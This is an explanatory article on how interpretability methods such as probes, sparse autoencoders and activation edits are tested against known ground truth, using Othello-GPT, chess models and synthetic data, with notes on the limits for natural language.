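# Testing interpretability methods against known concepts: board games, synthetic data and the limits for natural language

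## What it means to test an interpretability method against known answers

Interpretability research studies which properties of an input a trained neural network represents and how it uses those representations to produce an output. Its methods produce claims such as "this direction stands for French text" or "this unit is active when there is a knight on f3". To test a method against known answers, researchers run it on cases where they already know the right answer, called the *ground truth*, and count how often the method's claims match it.

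Nobody knows the right answers for most of what goes on inside a language model, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude. So researchers have looked for cases where they do know them: models that have learned to predict Othello or chess moves, artificial data made from a dictionary of features that the experimenter wrote, and small networks with a mechanism deliberately put in. Passing these tests doesn't settle whether a method can be trusted on ordinary text, which is a harder question.

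### Activations, features and superposition

A language model receives text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. For each token at each layer, it computes a vector of numbers called an *activation*. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, every layer adds its result to a running vector called the residual stream. The activation at layer ten is the token's starting vector plus everything the first ten layers have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this stream as the channel through which the network's components exchange information. Most interpretability methods are applied to the residual stream.

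A *feature* is a property that the network itself represents. Researchers usually assume that a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and that the further an activation extends along this direction, the more strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues regard this assumption as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, because some well-documented representations do not fit it.

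Why directions, and not single neurons? Because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of a neuron that is active both on French text and on text in Base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits. The standard explanation is *superposition*: the network represents more features than it has dimensions, by giving them directions that are not quite perpendicular. In symbols, an activation x is approximately

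x ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where the v's are the feature directions, the a's are their strengths, and m is much larger than the number of dimensions. The directions overlap, so features interfere with one another, but the interference stays tolerable as long as only a few strengths differ from zero at any one time. Superposition remains a hypothesis about large language models. Neurons can respond to several things even in a network with enough neurons to go round, so mixed neurons alone do not prove it.

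### Probes, and how to score a detector

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a chosen property from a model's activations. To test whether a layer carries information about whether a text is French, a researcher runs labeled French and non-French texts through the model, records the activations at that layer, and trains the probe to tell the two groups apart. The researcher then judges the probe by its score on texts outside the training set. A linear probe consists of a single direction in activation space and a threshold.

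Plain accuracy is a poor score for rare properties. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 chess positions have a knight on f3, and that a detector is active on 50 positions, 48 of which really have the knight. Its *precision*, the share of its detections that are right, is 48/50, or 0.96. Its *recall*, the share of the real cases that it detects, is 48/100, or 0.48. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two:

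F1 = 2 × 0.96 × 0.48 / (0.96 + 0.48) = 0.64

If a concept is present in 10% of positions, a detector that is always on has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, for an F1 of about 0.18. Accuracy can also mislead, because a detector that is always off is correct on 90% of positions without ever detecting the concept.

High precision with low recall is often informative. Rai and colleagues point out that neurons with this profile for "French text" may encode something narrower, such as "French noun". If so, the neurons are fine as detectors, but the researcher has tested them against the wrong concept.

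### Sparse autoencoders

Probes find only what someone thought to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ + b

The d's are directions that the SAE has learned, the z's measure how active each direction is (zero or more, and mostly zero), and b is a constant vector, the bias. One unit of the SAE, with its z and its d, is a *latent*. The formula deliberately resembles the superposition formula, because the hope is that each d will match one of the network's own v's. Some papers call latents "features", which assumes this match before it has been tested.

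The SAE has two parts. An encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights, adds a bias and, in the standard version, sets negative results to zero, which gives the z's. A decoder then applies the formula above to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The squared distance penalises poor reconstruction, the sum penalises activity, and the constant λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The sum stands in for the number of active latents, which would be the better quantity to penalise but changes in jumps and so provides no useful gradient for training. The sum also pushes every z below its proper value. Designers have to hold the d's at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking the z's and stretching the d's, without increasing sparsity. Newer designs such as TopK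 drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values.

These dictionaries are large. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 latents for activations of 2,304 numbers from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The latents have no names, so a person or another model has to look at the texts on which a latent is active and guess what it stands for.

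### Methods that always return something

A probe always has an accuracy, and an SAE always produces a dictionary. Neither will report that there was nothing to find.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a probe's score can come from the probe itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at every occurrence, and trained the same probes to predict those tags. No network represents these random tags, so any accuracy above chance comes from the probe memorising each word's tag. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes look equally good on the real task alone, but the second could have scored nearly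 as well there even if the activations contained no grammatical information.

The corresponding check for SAEs is to train them on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on open Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model described each sampled latent, then tried to identify from the description the tokens on which the latent was active. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model and were further apart in the small ones.

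The latents that the SAEs found in the random networks may well have described something real, but it was a property of the text rather than something the networks had learned. Language is itself sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Latents from the random networks tended to respond to one token or a handful, while those from the trained networks became less tied to single tokens in later layers.

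Even for the same trained model, the answer is not unique. According to Barez and colleagues, SAEs that differ only in their random starting point often share fewer than half of their latents.

### What researchers have used in place of the answers

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* that nobody knows what a gold-standard dictionary for a language model would look like. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, likewise notes that current benchmarks rely on *proxy metrics*, scores that stand in for a comparison with the true features. A good proxy should rise as the sparse autoencoder gets closer to the true features, but researchers can check this directly only on synthetic models, whose features they defined themselves.

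The simplest proxy is *L0*, the average number of latents active per input. For instance, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs at L0 values of 80 and 160. A low L0 gives a short description of each input, which can still be wrong.

L0 usually appears next to *explained variance*, the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction reproduces:

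1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the mean activation. A score of 1 is a perfect reconstruction, and 0 is no better than guessing the mean every time. The trouble is that different dictionaries can rebuild the same activations. On synthetic data with known features, Korznikov and colleagues found three of four SAE designs explaining about 71% of the variance while recovering only 7–9% of the features.

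Explained variance also gives errors of equal size equal weight, even when some would badly damage the model's next prediction. A related score, loss recovered, addresses this by putting the reconstruction back into the model and measuring how much of its predictive performance remains. Loss recovered is an improvement, but it evaluates the whole reconstruction at once, so it cannot validate any individual latent.

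The remaining option is to look at examples. Human raters have scored their confidence in an interpretation from 0 to 3, or marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule covered at least 80% of its strongest responses. Language models now do much of this rating and labelling. The scores depend heavily on which examples are used. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reports much lower scores on randomly chosen text fragments than on a mixture that included the strongest examples, although the SAE latents still beat the baselines. Even a perfect score would show only that someone can describe when the latent is active, not that the network has a feature there.

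Korznikov and colleagues tested several of these proxies on SAEs whose ability to learn was restricted. When they kept each decoder direction close to a random starting direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.8), automated interpretability was 0.88, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The constraint still allowed some learning, which weakens this evidence slightly. Up to 36% of a direction's squared length could still be learned, and freezing the decoder completely reduced explained variance in one design from 0.85 to 0.58. Even so, the automated interpretability score barely distinguished the constrained SAE from the ordinary one, so it is a poor measure of how well an SAE has learned.

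### Three kinds of ground truth

"Known answers" can mean quite different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The ground truth can be a fact about the world that the input describes. The list of moves in a chess game fixes the position of every piece, so a short program can work out whether a knight is on f3. Karvonen and colleagues score SAEs by computing how well individual latents detect such facts.

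A model's *circuit* is the subset of components that carries out a particular computation. A researcher has ground truth about the circuit, or about the model's inner features, only if someone put them there, by generating activations from a written dictionary or by building a network to a specification.

Ground truth can also be about behaviour, meaning what the model outputs. Anyone who can run a model has this, including for language models. The chess model of Karvonen and colleagues predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, which is good reason to suspect that it tracks the board somehow. But many different internal mechanisms could produce the same moves.

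A researcher can know the exact state of the board without knowing which features the model uses to represent it. Suppose an SAE trained on a chess model has no latent for "knight on f3". The SAE may have missed that feature, or the model may never have had it and may instead represent common arrangements of several pieces. In the second case, an SAE that found those arrangements would be correct but would score lower. A score against the board therefore always tests both the method and the researcher's guess about how the model divides up the game. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are sensitive to such preconceptions. A high score is not conclusive either, because a latent can match a fact about the board by tracking a simpler fact about the move list that happens to correlate with it.

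### Decoding information and using it

Even if a probe recovers the board from a model's activations and the usual controls rule out luck, the model may not use the board to choose its output. Hewitt and Liang observe that if activations preserve the input without loss, a sufficiently powerful probe with enough data can learn any task from them. This is a serious problem for board games because the moves completely determine the position, so a strong enough probe could compute the position from the moves itself.

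In practice, too, a model can contain information without using it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the last layer picked out the right answer with an accuracy of 0.739, compared with about 0.02 by chance, on trials where the model had given a wrong answer.

To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers *intervene* by changing an activation while the model is running and observing the output. Rai and colleagues illustrate the usual procedure with a question about capital cities.

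1. Run the model on "The capital city of France is" and store the activations. The model predicts "Paris".
2. Run it on "The capital city of Italy is" and store those too. It predicts "Rome".
3. Run the France prompt again, but replace the activation of one component with its stored value from the Italy run.

If the model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" collapses, the component was necessary for the original answer. The reverse experiment starts from the Italy prompt and restores a single component from the France run to test how far that component is sufficient to bring "Paris" back. Barez and colleagues add specificity as a criterion, meaning that the change should affect the behaviour in question and leave others alone. The same logic applies to a direction found by a probe or an SAE. If the direction represents a knight on f3 and the model uses it, pushing the activation along it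 should change the predicted moves as a knight on f3 would.

Interventions can also give misleading results. Setting a component to zero may put the network in a state that never occurred in training, so the output may get worse for reasons unrelated to the information removed. Replacing the component's value with its average is less risky but can cause the same problem. If the normal values lie on a circle, for example, their mean is at the centre, where no normal value is. Substituting a value from another real input, as in the procedure above, largely avoids this.

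A successful intervention also does not reveal what a component carries. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) shows that probes and interventions can give different results in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the positions showing the objects, but swapping the activations there no longer changed the answer. In the middle layers, swapping them did change the answer, although probes could recover little of the count. A researcher using only probes would have singled out the final layer, while one using only interventions could not have told whether the middle layers carried the count or some intermediate signal.

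## Othello: reading a known board out of a model trained on moves

As in chess, the moves of an Othello game determine the whole board, so researchers know the true board state. They trained a network on move lists alone and then tried to read the board from its activations. The simplest kind of probe did badly at first because of the labels it was trained on.

### The game and its move lists

Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Four discs fill the centre at the start, and Black moves first. A move is legal only if the new disc *flanks* some of the opponent's discs, trapping them in a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) between the new disc and another disc of the mover's colour. The trapped discs then flip to the mover's colour. A player who cannot flank anything misses a turn. Discs never move or leave the board, so an occupied square stays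 occupied, but the disc on it can change colour many times.

The rows run from A to H from the top, and the columns from 1 to 8 from the left. Black starts on D4 and E5, White on D5 and E4. If Black opens with C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5, so it turns black. The record of this game so far is "C5", with no colours and no mention of D5. A reader of the record who wants to know what is on D5 after thirty moves has to work out every flip along the way.

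### Othello-GPT

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million such records in *Emergent World Representations*. It has 8 layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary is 60 tokens, one for each square that a player can fill, and the tokens contain no information about the board's layout, such as the fact that C4 lies below B4. The training games consist of random legal moves, so training does not reward good play. The model predicts best when it gives every legal move the same probability.

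The model's top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. To test whether the model had memorised its games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opens with C5, which removes a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02%. A version trained on a much smaller set of human championship games had an error rate of 5.17%.

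Checking only whether Othello-GPT's top prediction is legal is a lenient test. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) adds up all the probability the model gives to illegal moves and finds that the total is small for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58.

### Black, white or empty

Li and colleagues then trained probes at each layer to label every square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20%, compared with about 27% on a network with random weights. Probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%, but stayed above 25% on the random network. If these probes were computing the board from the moves themselves, they should have done better on the random network too.

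The model seemed to represent the board, but not as directions in activation space. Li and colleagues concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". This would have been a problem for much interpretability research, which looks for directions.

The earlier reading was wrong, or at least incomplete. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes a neuron in layer 5 that seemed to detect a white disc on D1 together with a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and the same pattern with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. This is hard to explain if the neuron responds to black and white, but makes sense if it responds to whose discs they are, since the player to move changes every turn.

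Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, using the model that Li and colleagues had trained. They relabelled each square as *mine*, *yours* or *empty*, from the current player's point of view. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy in the best layer. With the old labels, the same type of linear probe on the same model never exceeded 75.0%, and even probes with a hidden layer reached at most 98.7%.

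### One position under both labellings

Suppose Black opens with C5, White replies C6 and Black plays D6. Each move flips only the disc on D5. The table tracks three of the central squares, where "mine" means the disc belongs to the player about to move.

| Last move | To move | D4 | D5 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | Black | black, mine | white, yours | white, yours |
| C5 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |
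| C6 | Black | black, mine | white, yours | white, yours |
| D6 | White | black, yours | black, yours | white, mine |

The disc on D4 keeps its colour, but its second label changes every turn because the point of view switches to the other player. The disc on D5 changes colour three times and is labelled "yours" throughout.

A little algebra shows why a linear probe cannot translate from one labelling to the other. For an occupied square, let a = 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t = 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when a × t = 1. But a linear probe reading a and t can only compute a weighted sum,

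αa + βt + c

and compare it with a threshold. The two black cases are (a, t) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and their scores average c. The two white cases are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and their scores also average c. So no threshold can put both black cases on one side and both white cases on the other. A hidden layer is enough to solve the problem, and Nanda's guess is that the original nonlinear probes were doing just this: reading two simple facts, whose turn it is and whose disc it is, and combining them.

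The 75% fits this account, because about 53% of squares are empty on average, so a probe that found all the empty squares and guessed the colour of the others at random would score about 76%. Nanda also trained separate linear probes on positions with Black to move and positions with White to move, which removes the difficulty by holding t constant. Both probes were nearly perfect, and their directions for a black disc were nearly opposite.

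### The wrong terms in the answer key

The black-and-white labels gave every square its true colour, but the model does not keep track of the game in those terms. A low score on these labels therefore looked exactly like a failure of linear probes, or like evidence that the model had no linear representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". In hindsight, "mine" and "yours" are the natural terms, since the rules treat the two players alike and the model has to predict moves for both.

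The more flexible probe had an error rate of only 1.7%, so nobody had a reason to question the labels, and its success supported a wrong conclusion about the form of the representation. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted beforehand that the probe was computing something on top of a linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of both Othello papers, had expected a truly nonlinear one.

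A tester who can change the labels after a bad score can eventually find some that fit. This is less of a concern here because the new labels did not need much tuning. They add only one fact, whose turn it is, and apply it to all 64 squares in the same way. Nanda and colleagues were also able to use the labels to change the model's moves, a test they had not fitted the labels to.

The first answer key, a list of board squares and their contents, also left out something the model represents. Nanda and colleagues found that the model linearly represents which discs the latest move flipped, with an F1 score of up to 0.97.

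### Editing the board inside the model

To test whether the model uses this board to predict moves, Li and colleagues edited its activations as it ran. For example, after Black plays C5, White can play C4, C6 or E6. If an edit turns the disc on D5 from black to white and changes nothing else, White's legal moves become B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. If the model uses its inner board, it should therefore stop predicting C6 and start predicting B5, D3 and F5. The model cannot have memorised what follows this position, because playing C5 always flips D5 and so no real game can reach it.

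To make such an edit, Li and colleagues ran the probe's training procedure with the roles reversed. Normally training adjusts the probe so that its output matches the board. Here they kept the probe fixed and adjusted the activation x so that the probe's output matched the board they wanted:

x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

L is the probe's error relative to the desired board, and α is the step size. The edit changes the activation at the latest move only. It begins partway through the network and is repeated at every later layer, because those layers would otherwise draw on information from before the edit and partly undo it.

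The score compares the model's N highest-ranked moves with the N legal moves on the edited board and counts false positives plus false negatives. In the example, N is five. If the model's top five were B5, C4, C6, D3 and E6, it would get one error for including C6 and one for leaving out F5. Errors always come in such pairs, so the average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 edits to boards that a real game could reach means about six wrong moves per hundred positions. Without any edit, the average was 2.68. On 1,000 unreachable boards, the average was 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it.

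With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could make the same kind of edit by adding a multiple of the probe's direction for a square's desired state to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 for no edit. For erasing a disc, the figures were 0.02, 0.11 and 2.73. Subtracting the "just flipped" direction for a disc that had just changed colour had a weaker but clear effect, lowering the errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

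These results are strong, but the edits are rather heavy-handed. Nanda and colleagues found that the model changed its predictions only if they edited enough layers. They suggest that later layers may still use the output of earlier ones, or that the network may compensate for the edit.

### What others have found since

The mine/yours result dates from 2023 and has held up well. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, by Yuan and Søgaard (2025), extended the experiment to seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. An unsupervised method for matching their representations to the board was up to 99% accurate, and the models had learned similar board features. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, by Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), uses the probe directions as a reference for checking descriptions of single neurons.

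The directions also carry over between games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained models on mixtures of ordinary Othello and altered versions. In one version only the outermost flanked discs flip, and in another the flanked discs disappear. Within a mixed model, using a probe trained on one game to edit the model's representation of the other game's board worked almost as well as using that game's own probe.

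The 2023 probes treat the board as 192 unrelated directions, three for each square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found more order than that. Their probe learns one vector r for each square and one vector f for each of the three states, and it turns the activation into a matrix B. The score for "square s is in state c" is

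rₛᵀ B f_c

so all squares share the same three state vectors. This probe also reached 99% accuracy, with 56,582 parameters against 98,304 for the linear probes, and Lee and colleagues could recover the ordinary linear directions from it. Edits made with either kind of probe brought the errors close to zero, including edits to several squares at once. They did search for the best edit strength separately on each test case, which flatters those figures somewhat. Mine/yours/empty was a much better answer key than black/white/empty, but it may still be a flattened version of what the model represents.

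Editing the board is more fragile than reading it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, a 2023 follow-up, found that the linear board affects the predicted moves only at certain layers around the middle of the network. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) retrained the model from scratch under simplified rules. In some versions a player may place a disc next to any of their own, and in some the discs never flip. The "reading" column below gives the share of a trivial guesser's errors that a linear probe removes. The "editing" column runs from −1, where the predictions still fit the old board, to +1, where they fit the edited one.

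| Rules | Reading | Editing with the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 |

The two middle results for editing varied a good deal between training runs, but the extremes are clear. In the last game, the probe is perfect but no edit works. Without flips, standard placement always puts the same colour on the same square, so a probe can get the colour from the move list and the model never needs to represent it separately. Ranking by probe score alone would have rated this model's inner board the best of the four.

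A failed edit does not prove that the model has no board representation to edit. Brodjian and colleagues also trained a network to produce a complete activation from a board, and wrote its output into the model. In the game with adjacent placement and flips, this scored +0.66, compared with +0.35 for the linear probe's edit.

### Probe edits in chess

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, tried the same kind of edit on a chess model. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games, and its recommended moves were legal 99.9% of the time. The edit removed the piece the model was most likely to move. They scored the edit by adding up the probability the model then gave to moves that were legal without that piece.

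Without an edit, this score was 41.0%, because the model gives some of its probability to moves by other pieces. Subtracting the linear probe's direction raised it to 88.8%. The choice of direction mattered, since subtracting a random vector of the same length left the model's first choice unchanged in almost 99% of cases. The 88.8% is still well below the 99.7% that the unedited model achieves on the real board, so the edit does some damage or has only part of its intended effect.

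Davis and colleagues also built edits from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in two ways. Both scored about 41%, so close to the score for no edit that the edits did almost nothing. The abstract calls this a 41% success rate, which makes it sound as if the edits worked two times in five. Davis and colleagues suspect that an SAE splits activations into parts that help reconstruction but do not correspond to the pieces and squares of chess.

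The probes did better, but Davis and colleagues consider it a serious constraint that probes need a ready-made list of concepts, which the rules of chess supply and natural language does not. Even two board games can need different lists. Labelling pieces as white or black had failed in Othello but worked for the chess probes, perhaps because chess pieces never change colour and the two sides start from different squares.

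## Othello: whether the known board is what the model computes with

Probes can read the board out of Othello-GPT, and edits to that board change the predicted moves. Neither result establishes which features the model uses. They could be the 192 facts the probes test for, which are whether each square is "mine", "yours" or "empty". But the model might represent the same information with other features, such as lines of three squares or sets of legal moves, and a probe could still work out the state of each square from them. Researchers who want to grade other methods against the board need to know which features the model uses.

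### Many small rules

Othello-GPT can't work out the board after thirty moves by replaying the game one move at a time, as a person would. It has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, and its board for a given move becomes nearly complete only at the end of layer 4. That leaves three layers in which the next move's board could build on it, but a replay would have to build one board on another thirty times. The model therefore has to work out the whole board more or less at once.

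Othello-GPT seems to work out the board partly with a large number of local rules. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the move sequence, and a part made of neurons (2,048 per layer in Othello-GPT), which works on one position at a time. Singh and colleagues describe neuron 421 in layer 1, which comes from earlier research, with this rule: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "yours".

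The four squares run down from the top edge of the board. Suppose White has discs on B4 and C4, Black has one on D4, and Black plays A4. The two white discs flip, so all four discs are now black. White moves next, so all four are "yours" from the current player's point of view, and the rule is right. The rule doesn't need to check D4, because the centre squares are never empty.

Now suppose that B4 was already black and only C4 was white, and that Black played A4 to flank something along the top row. Nothing in the column flips, and C4 stays white. The rule still marks C4 as yours, because it checks whether the squares are occupied but not by which color. Other parts of the network must correct the mistake, since the finished board is right on more than 99% of squares. The rule also covers only one column. The same pattern one column over needs its own rule, whereas a programmer would write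 the flanking rule once and apply it everywhere.

Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a predicted activation. The questions could be about the state of each square (192 possible questions), the last move (64) and the discs it flipped (64). They used 6,000 games to fit the trees and allowed at most four questions on any path. Together, the paths that end in high activation form a readable rule, made of alternatives such as "C1 is empty, D2 is yours and E3 is mine", a combination that makes C1 a legal move along a diagonal.

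In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45%). Some of the remaining neurons may follow rules with five or more conditions, which a tree of this size cannot express, and others may not follow rules at all.

A tree could predict a neuron's activation perfectly even if the neuron had no effect on the model's moves, so Singh and colleagues also intervened. When they replaced the rule-like neurons in whole layers with the outputs of their trees, the model's accuracy at predicting legal moves stayed high. When they set the same neurons to zero or to their average, accuracy fell sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6. Together, these results show that the neurons affect the model's predictions and that the trees reproduce most of that effect.

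In a finer test, Singh and colleagues checked whether the individual rules in the trees describe what the neurons do. For each of the 60 playable squares, they picked two patterns that make a move there legal, such as a diagonal and a row, and switched off the neurons whose rules matched the first pattern. If the rules are right, this should lower the probability of the move when the first pattern makes it legal, but not when only the second does. The table gives the share of positions in which the probability fell below a given fraction of its original value.

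| Probability falls below | All 60 squares, first pattern | All 60 squares, second pattern | 48 outer squares, first pattern | 48 outer squares, second pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of original | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |
| 5% of original | 19.1% | 6.2% | 23.9% | 4.0% |
| 10% of original | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |

The abstract describes the effect as about 5 to 10 times stronger for the first pattern. This holds for the outer squares at the stricter thresholds, but over all 60 squares the ratio is only three to four. Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares around the centre after seeing poor results there. Even at the loosest threshold, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in about two thirds of cases. The rules are real, but the model evidently has other ways of reaching the same prediction.

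These findings partly support using the board as an answer key, since the rules are written in terms of squares. But a neuron for "C1 is legal along this diagonal" represents a combination of squares. Scored as a detector for "D2 is yours", it would have perfect precision and poor recall, even though it works correctly.

### What a list of squares leaves out

The 192 probe directions also have something in common that a list cannot show. The probe of Lee and colleagues combines a square vector r and a state vector f through a matrix B. This matrix has 52 × 2 entries, each a reading of the activation x along one direction, mᵢⱼ · x, so the score for a square and a state is

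rₛᵀ B f_c = Σᵢⱼ rₛᵢ f_cⱼ (mᵢⱼ · x) = w · x, with w = Σᵢⱼ rₛᵢ f_cⱼ mᵢⱼ

This probe is linear, but its 192 directions w are all mixtures of the same 104 vectors, in proportions that depend only on the square and the state. Lee and colleagues could therefore recover the ordinary linear directions from it.

B is called the *binding matrix* because it records which state goes with which square. In the ideal case, it is the sum of 64 products, one per square, each the product of the square's vector and the vector for its current state. To change D5 from mine to yours, one subtracts the product for "D5" and "mine" and adds the product for "D5" and "yours". The state vectors need only two dimensions, one to separate empty squares from occupied ones and one to separate mine from yours.

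To test whether any compressed version of the 192 directions would work as well as their probe, Lee and colleagues tried a standard compression method that assumes nothing about squares or colours. With the same number of parameters, it reached 85% accuracy, compared with 99% for the probe. It needed 50% more parameters to match the probe.

The square vectors also reflect the layout of the board, which the model was never given. About 60% of the squares whose vectors are closest to a given square's vector are its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns accounts for 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors are. When Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards, the 54% fell to 24%, so some of the pattern comes from the probe and the statistics of the game.

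This does not prove that the model itself combines squares with colours, and Lee and colleagues do not claim that it does. With 64 numbers per square vector instead of 52, their probe is another way of writing the ordinary one. But the work does show a weakness of the flat list, in which "D4 is mine" is no more closely related to "D5 is mine" than to "H8 is empty". A method could find all 192 directions and get a perfect score without revealing that they are built from squares and colours.

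### One record, two boards

In ordinary Othello, every list of moves has exactly one correct board. This isn't true for the models that Chawla and colleagues trained on two games at once. In the variant where only the outermost flanked discs flip, a move that flanks one or two discs has the usual effect, but a move that flanks three leaves the middle one unchanged. Until someone makes a move that only one of the games allows, it is impossible to tell from the list which game is being played, and two different boards can both be correct.

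The model mostly uses one shared representation for both games rather than two separate copies. The probe directions for the two games differ most on the squares where the games most often disagree. A small circuit handles these disagreements. Neurons in the fourth layer identify the squares on which the two boards differ, and a single attention head in the fifth layer passes on most of this information.

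To test the circuit, Chawla and colleagues took records that fitted both games and measured the probability the model gave to moves that were legal in only one of them. Moves legal only in ordinary Othello received a 0.48 share of this probability. Pushing the circuit's activations toward ordinary Othello raised this share to 0.68, and pushing them toward the variant lowered it to 0.01. The same push on the next most important head in the fifth layer had no effect.

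Another pair of games had identical rules but used different tokens for the squares. The probe directions for the two versions were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.03. A rotation of the whole space raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment. The model had learned the same board for both versions, which is hard to explain if its representation only reflects how particular tokens are used.

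An answer key is most problematic for the variant in which flanked discs disappear and players may place a disc next to any of their own. Random games under these rules very rarely stay legal in ordinary Othello for more than about a dozen moves, so a longer record that fits both games almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello. On such records, probes at the fifth layer recovered the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy and the variant's board with about 67%.

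The second board is as correct under its own rules as the first, and its probe works well on typical games of the variant. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward the variant at the second layer, the probe's accuracy rose from 67% to 77%. The low score therefore came at least partly from the model, which had largely stopped representing a board it hardly needed. A tester who knew only the variant's rules would have attributed the low score to the probe.

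### Different routes to the same board

If a model computes with the board, its predictions shouldn't depend on how the game reached a position. For example, with Black starting on D4 and E5 and White on D5 and E4, the records E3 F5 C6 C5 D6 and E3 F5 D6 C5 C6 lead to the same position with White to move, so the same continuations are legal after both. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into two tests that need only the model's outputs in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*.

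The *compression* test takes two game records that reach the same board. It samples 30 continuations from the model after the first record and checks whether the model also accepts them after the second, meaning that it gives every move a probability above 1%. The pair fails if any continuation is rejected. The *distinction* test takes two different boards and looks for continuations that separate them, meaning that they are legal after one board but not the other. It compares the continuations that the model accepts after only one board with the ones that truly separate the two. Precision is the share of the model's separating continuations that are correct, and recall is the share of the true ones that the model's set includes.

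The tests use long continuations because different boards often allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and 1,000 rows and is played until the board is full. A model that picks a column at random contains no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in over 99% of positions.

They applied the tests to both of the models that Li and colleagues had trained, one on random games and one on championship games.

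| Model | Compression | Distinction: precision | Distinction: recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

According to Vafa and colleagues, the two models perform similarly on the older tests, which check whether the next move is legal and whether a probe can read the board. But the championship model does not treat identical boards as the same, even though a probe can read the board from it. This is the clearest evidence that a decodable board is not enough to show that the model computes with it.

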